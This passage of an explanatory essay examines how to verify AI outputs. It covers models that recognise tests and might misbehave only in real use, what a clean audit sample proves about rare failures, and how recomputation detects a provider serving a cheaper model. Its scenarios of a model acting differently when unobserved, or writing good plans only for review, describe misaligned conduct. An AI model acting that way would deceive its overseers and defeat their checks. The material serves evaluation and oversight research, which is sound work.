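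Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real uses for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 if its ratings follow bell curves of equal width. If it misbehaves whenever it believes nobody is testing it, it would do so in 20% of tests and 80% of real uses, so the tests would understate how often it misbehaves in real use by a factor of four.

This is a worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. But models sometimes mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues write that, in Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model did so rose from 20% to 80% during training.

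Counting such remarks can miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal values anyone can inspect. In all six, a simple measurement of those values distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal measurement barely predicted which answers would give one. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

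Storing the plans before the draw avoids the problem only if the reviewed plans and the plans put to real use come from the same batch. If a team reviews plans from a practice exercise and later asks for real ones, the model can write good plans for the exercise and bad ones for real use.

### What a clean sample says about rare failures

If m random checks find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/m, a result known as the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, all m checks pass with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For example, if 300 checks find no failures, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce no failures in 300 checks less than 5% of the time.

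If a team plans to use a million outputs, a failure rate just under 1% still allows almost 10,000 bad ones. The team would need three million clean checks to show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million is bad, and about 28 million to meet the 2^-40 standard of cut-and-choose. Garbled circuits can tolerate a few bad copies, so a sample that rules out many bad copies is enough. A sample of AI outputs offers much less reassurance if a single failure could do serious harm.

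The rule also assumes that a check always detects a failure when there is one. If a check detects a failure only with probability τ, the bound after m clean checks becomes 3/(mτ). For 300 clean checks, the bound rises from 1% to 1.8% if τ is 0.55, and to 5.5% if τ is 0.182, the share of the citation errors that GPT-5.5 caught. If τ is unknown, the sample gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

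*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a related correction for audits that do find failures. Suppose a system acts as intended in 95 cases and fails in ten, and the audit finds five of the ten. The audited success rate is 95 out of 100, or 95%, but the true rate is 95 out of 105, or 90.5%. An auditor who knows that the audit finds half of all failures can double the five to calculate the true rate. Without knowing the detection rate, the auditor learns only that the true rate is no higher than 95%.

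Checks that aren't independent weaken the bound further. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports no errors in 178 claims made by an AI code-review system. The rule of three would put the error rate below 1.7%. The paper gives 2.1%, which matches a stricter two-sided calculation. But the claims came from repeated runs on only eight cases, and the paper doesn't treat this figure as a real upper bound. If all the claims about a case were right or wrong together, there would be only eight independent checks, and the bound would be 31%.

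It may be possible to estimate the risk of rare failures before one happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to cause a certain bad behaviour. It then fits the highest of these probabilities with an extreme-value distribution, the kind of curve engineers use to predict rare floods, and forecasts how the risk grows as people send more queries.

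The forecast relies on future queries being similar to the test queries. The paper suggests building test sets from past use or running small trials to make this more likely. Neither step would help much against a model that recognises tests or waits for a particular opportunity.

### Recomputing what a system ran

The checks of AI work most like opening a garbled circuit are those that test which computation somebody ran. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to enforce rules on the training of large AI models. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how training had produced it. An inspector could then pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it and compare the result with the next snapshot. Shavit left several technical problems open, including how to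 make such a proof reliable.

Researchers have made more measurable progress on checking inference, which means running a finished model. A company that sells access to a model might secretly use a cheaper version. The customer can test this by running the agreed model on the same input, but the results often differ slightly even when the company is honest.

The differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. The order of additions inside a model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the word with the highest score.

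Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far an output departs from the expected one. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. If the company and the customer agree on the seed for the noise, the check works as follows:

1. The company returns its output, which fixes every token.
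2. The customer feeds the whole output through a trusted copy of the model, so one early difference doesn't change everything that follows.
3. For each token, the customer calculates how far the company's choice falls below the highest total. The result is zero if the two choices match.
4. The customer averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

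Suppose the customer's totals are 7.31 for "blue", 7.30 for "green" and 4.10 for "red". If the company returned "green", the gap from the highest total is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3.21 for "red" would be much more suspicious.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But if each token matched with probability 98%, a 300-token answer would match completely only about once in 430 attempts, so a check that required a perfect match would reject nearly every honest company. Averaging the gaps works far better. With 300 tokens, it distinguished the agreed model from a version compressed to four bits per number with an AUROC above 0.999.

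Small changes can be harder to detect when the two sides use different chips. For one model, the method still reliably detected all four deviations tested within a few thousand tokens. For another, the differences between two types of chip partly hid a slight increase in random noise. The threshold has to allow for the variation among all honest setups, so a dishonest company can hide changes that fall within that range.

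A second method needs only two tokens to detect the compressed model with the same accuracy. The company sends short fingerprints of the model's internal values, and the customer recomputes them. But a match shows only that the model could have processed the text, so the company could write any text it liked, run the model on it and send valid fingerprints. The customer can detect this by checking the tokens against the agreed seed.

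Better software could make exact comparison possible again. If both sides use the same chips and fix the order of additions, an honest rerun gives identical results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the server generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation and goes back to redo the text if the results differ.

The company could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the right model, but this is even less practical than it was for garbled circuits. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. The customer can repeat the calculation in less time than the company took to produce the answer, because the customer can process all the tokens at once.

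The customer doesn't have to recheck every answer. If a company used the cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 conclusive random checks would catch it 95% of the time. The same number of checks would almost certainly miss a company that altered one answer in a million. They also wouldn't catch a harmful plan written by the agreed model, because recomputing an output only tests whether that model produced it.
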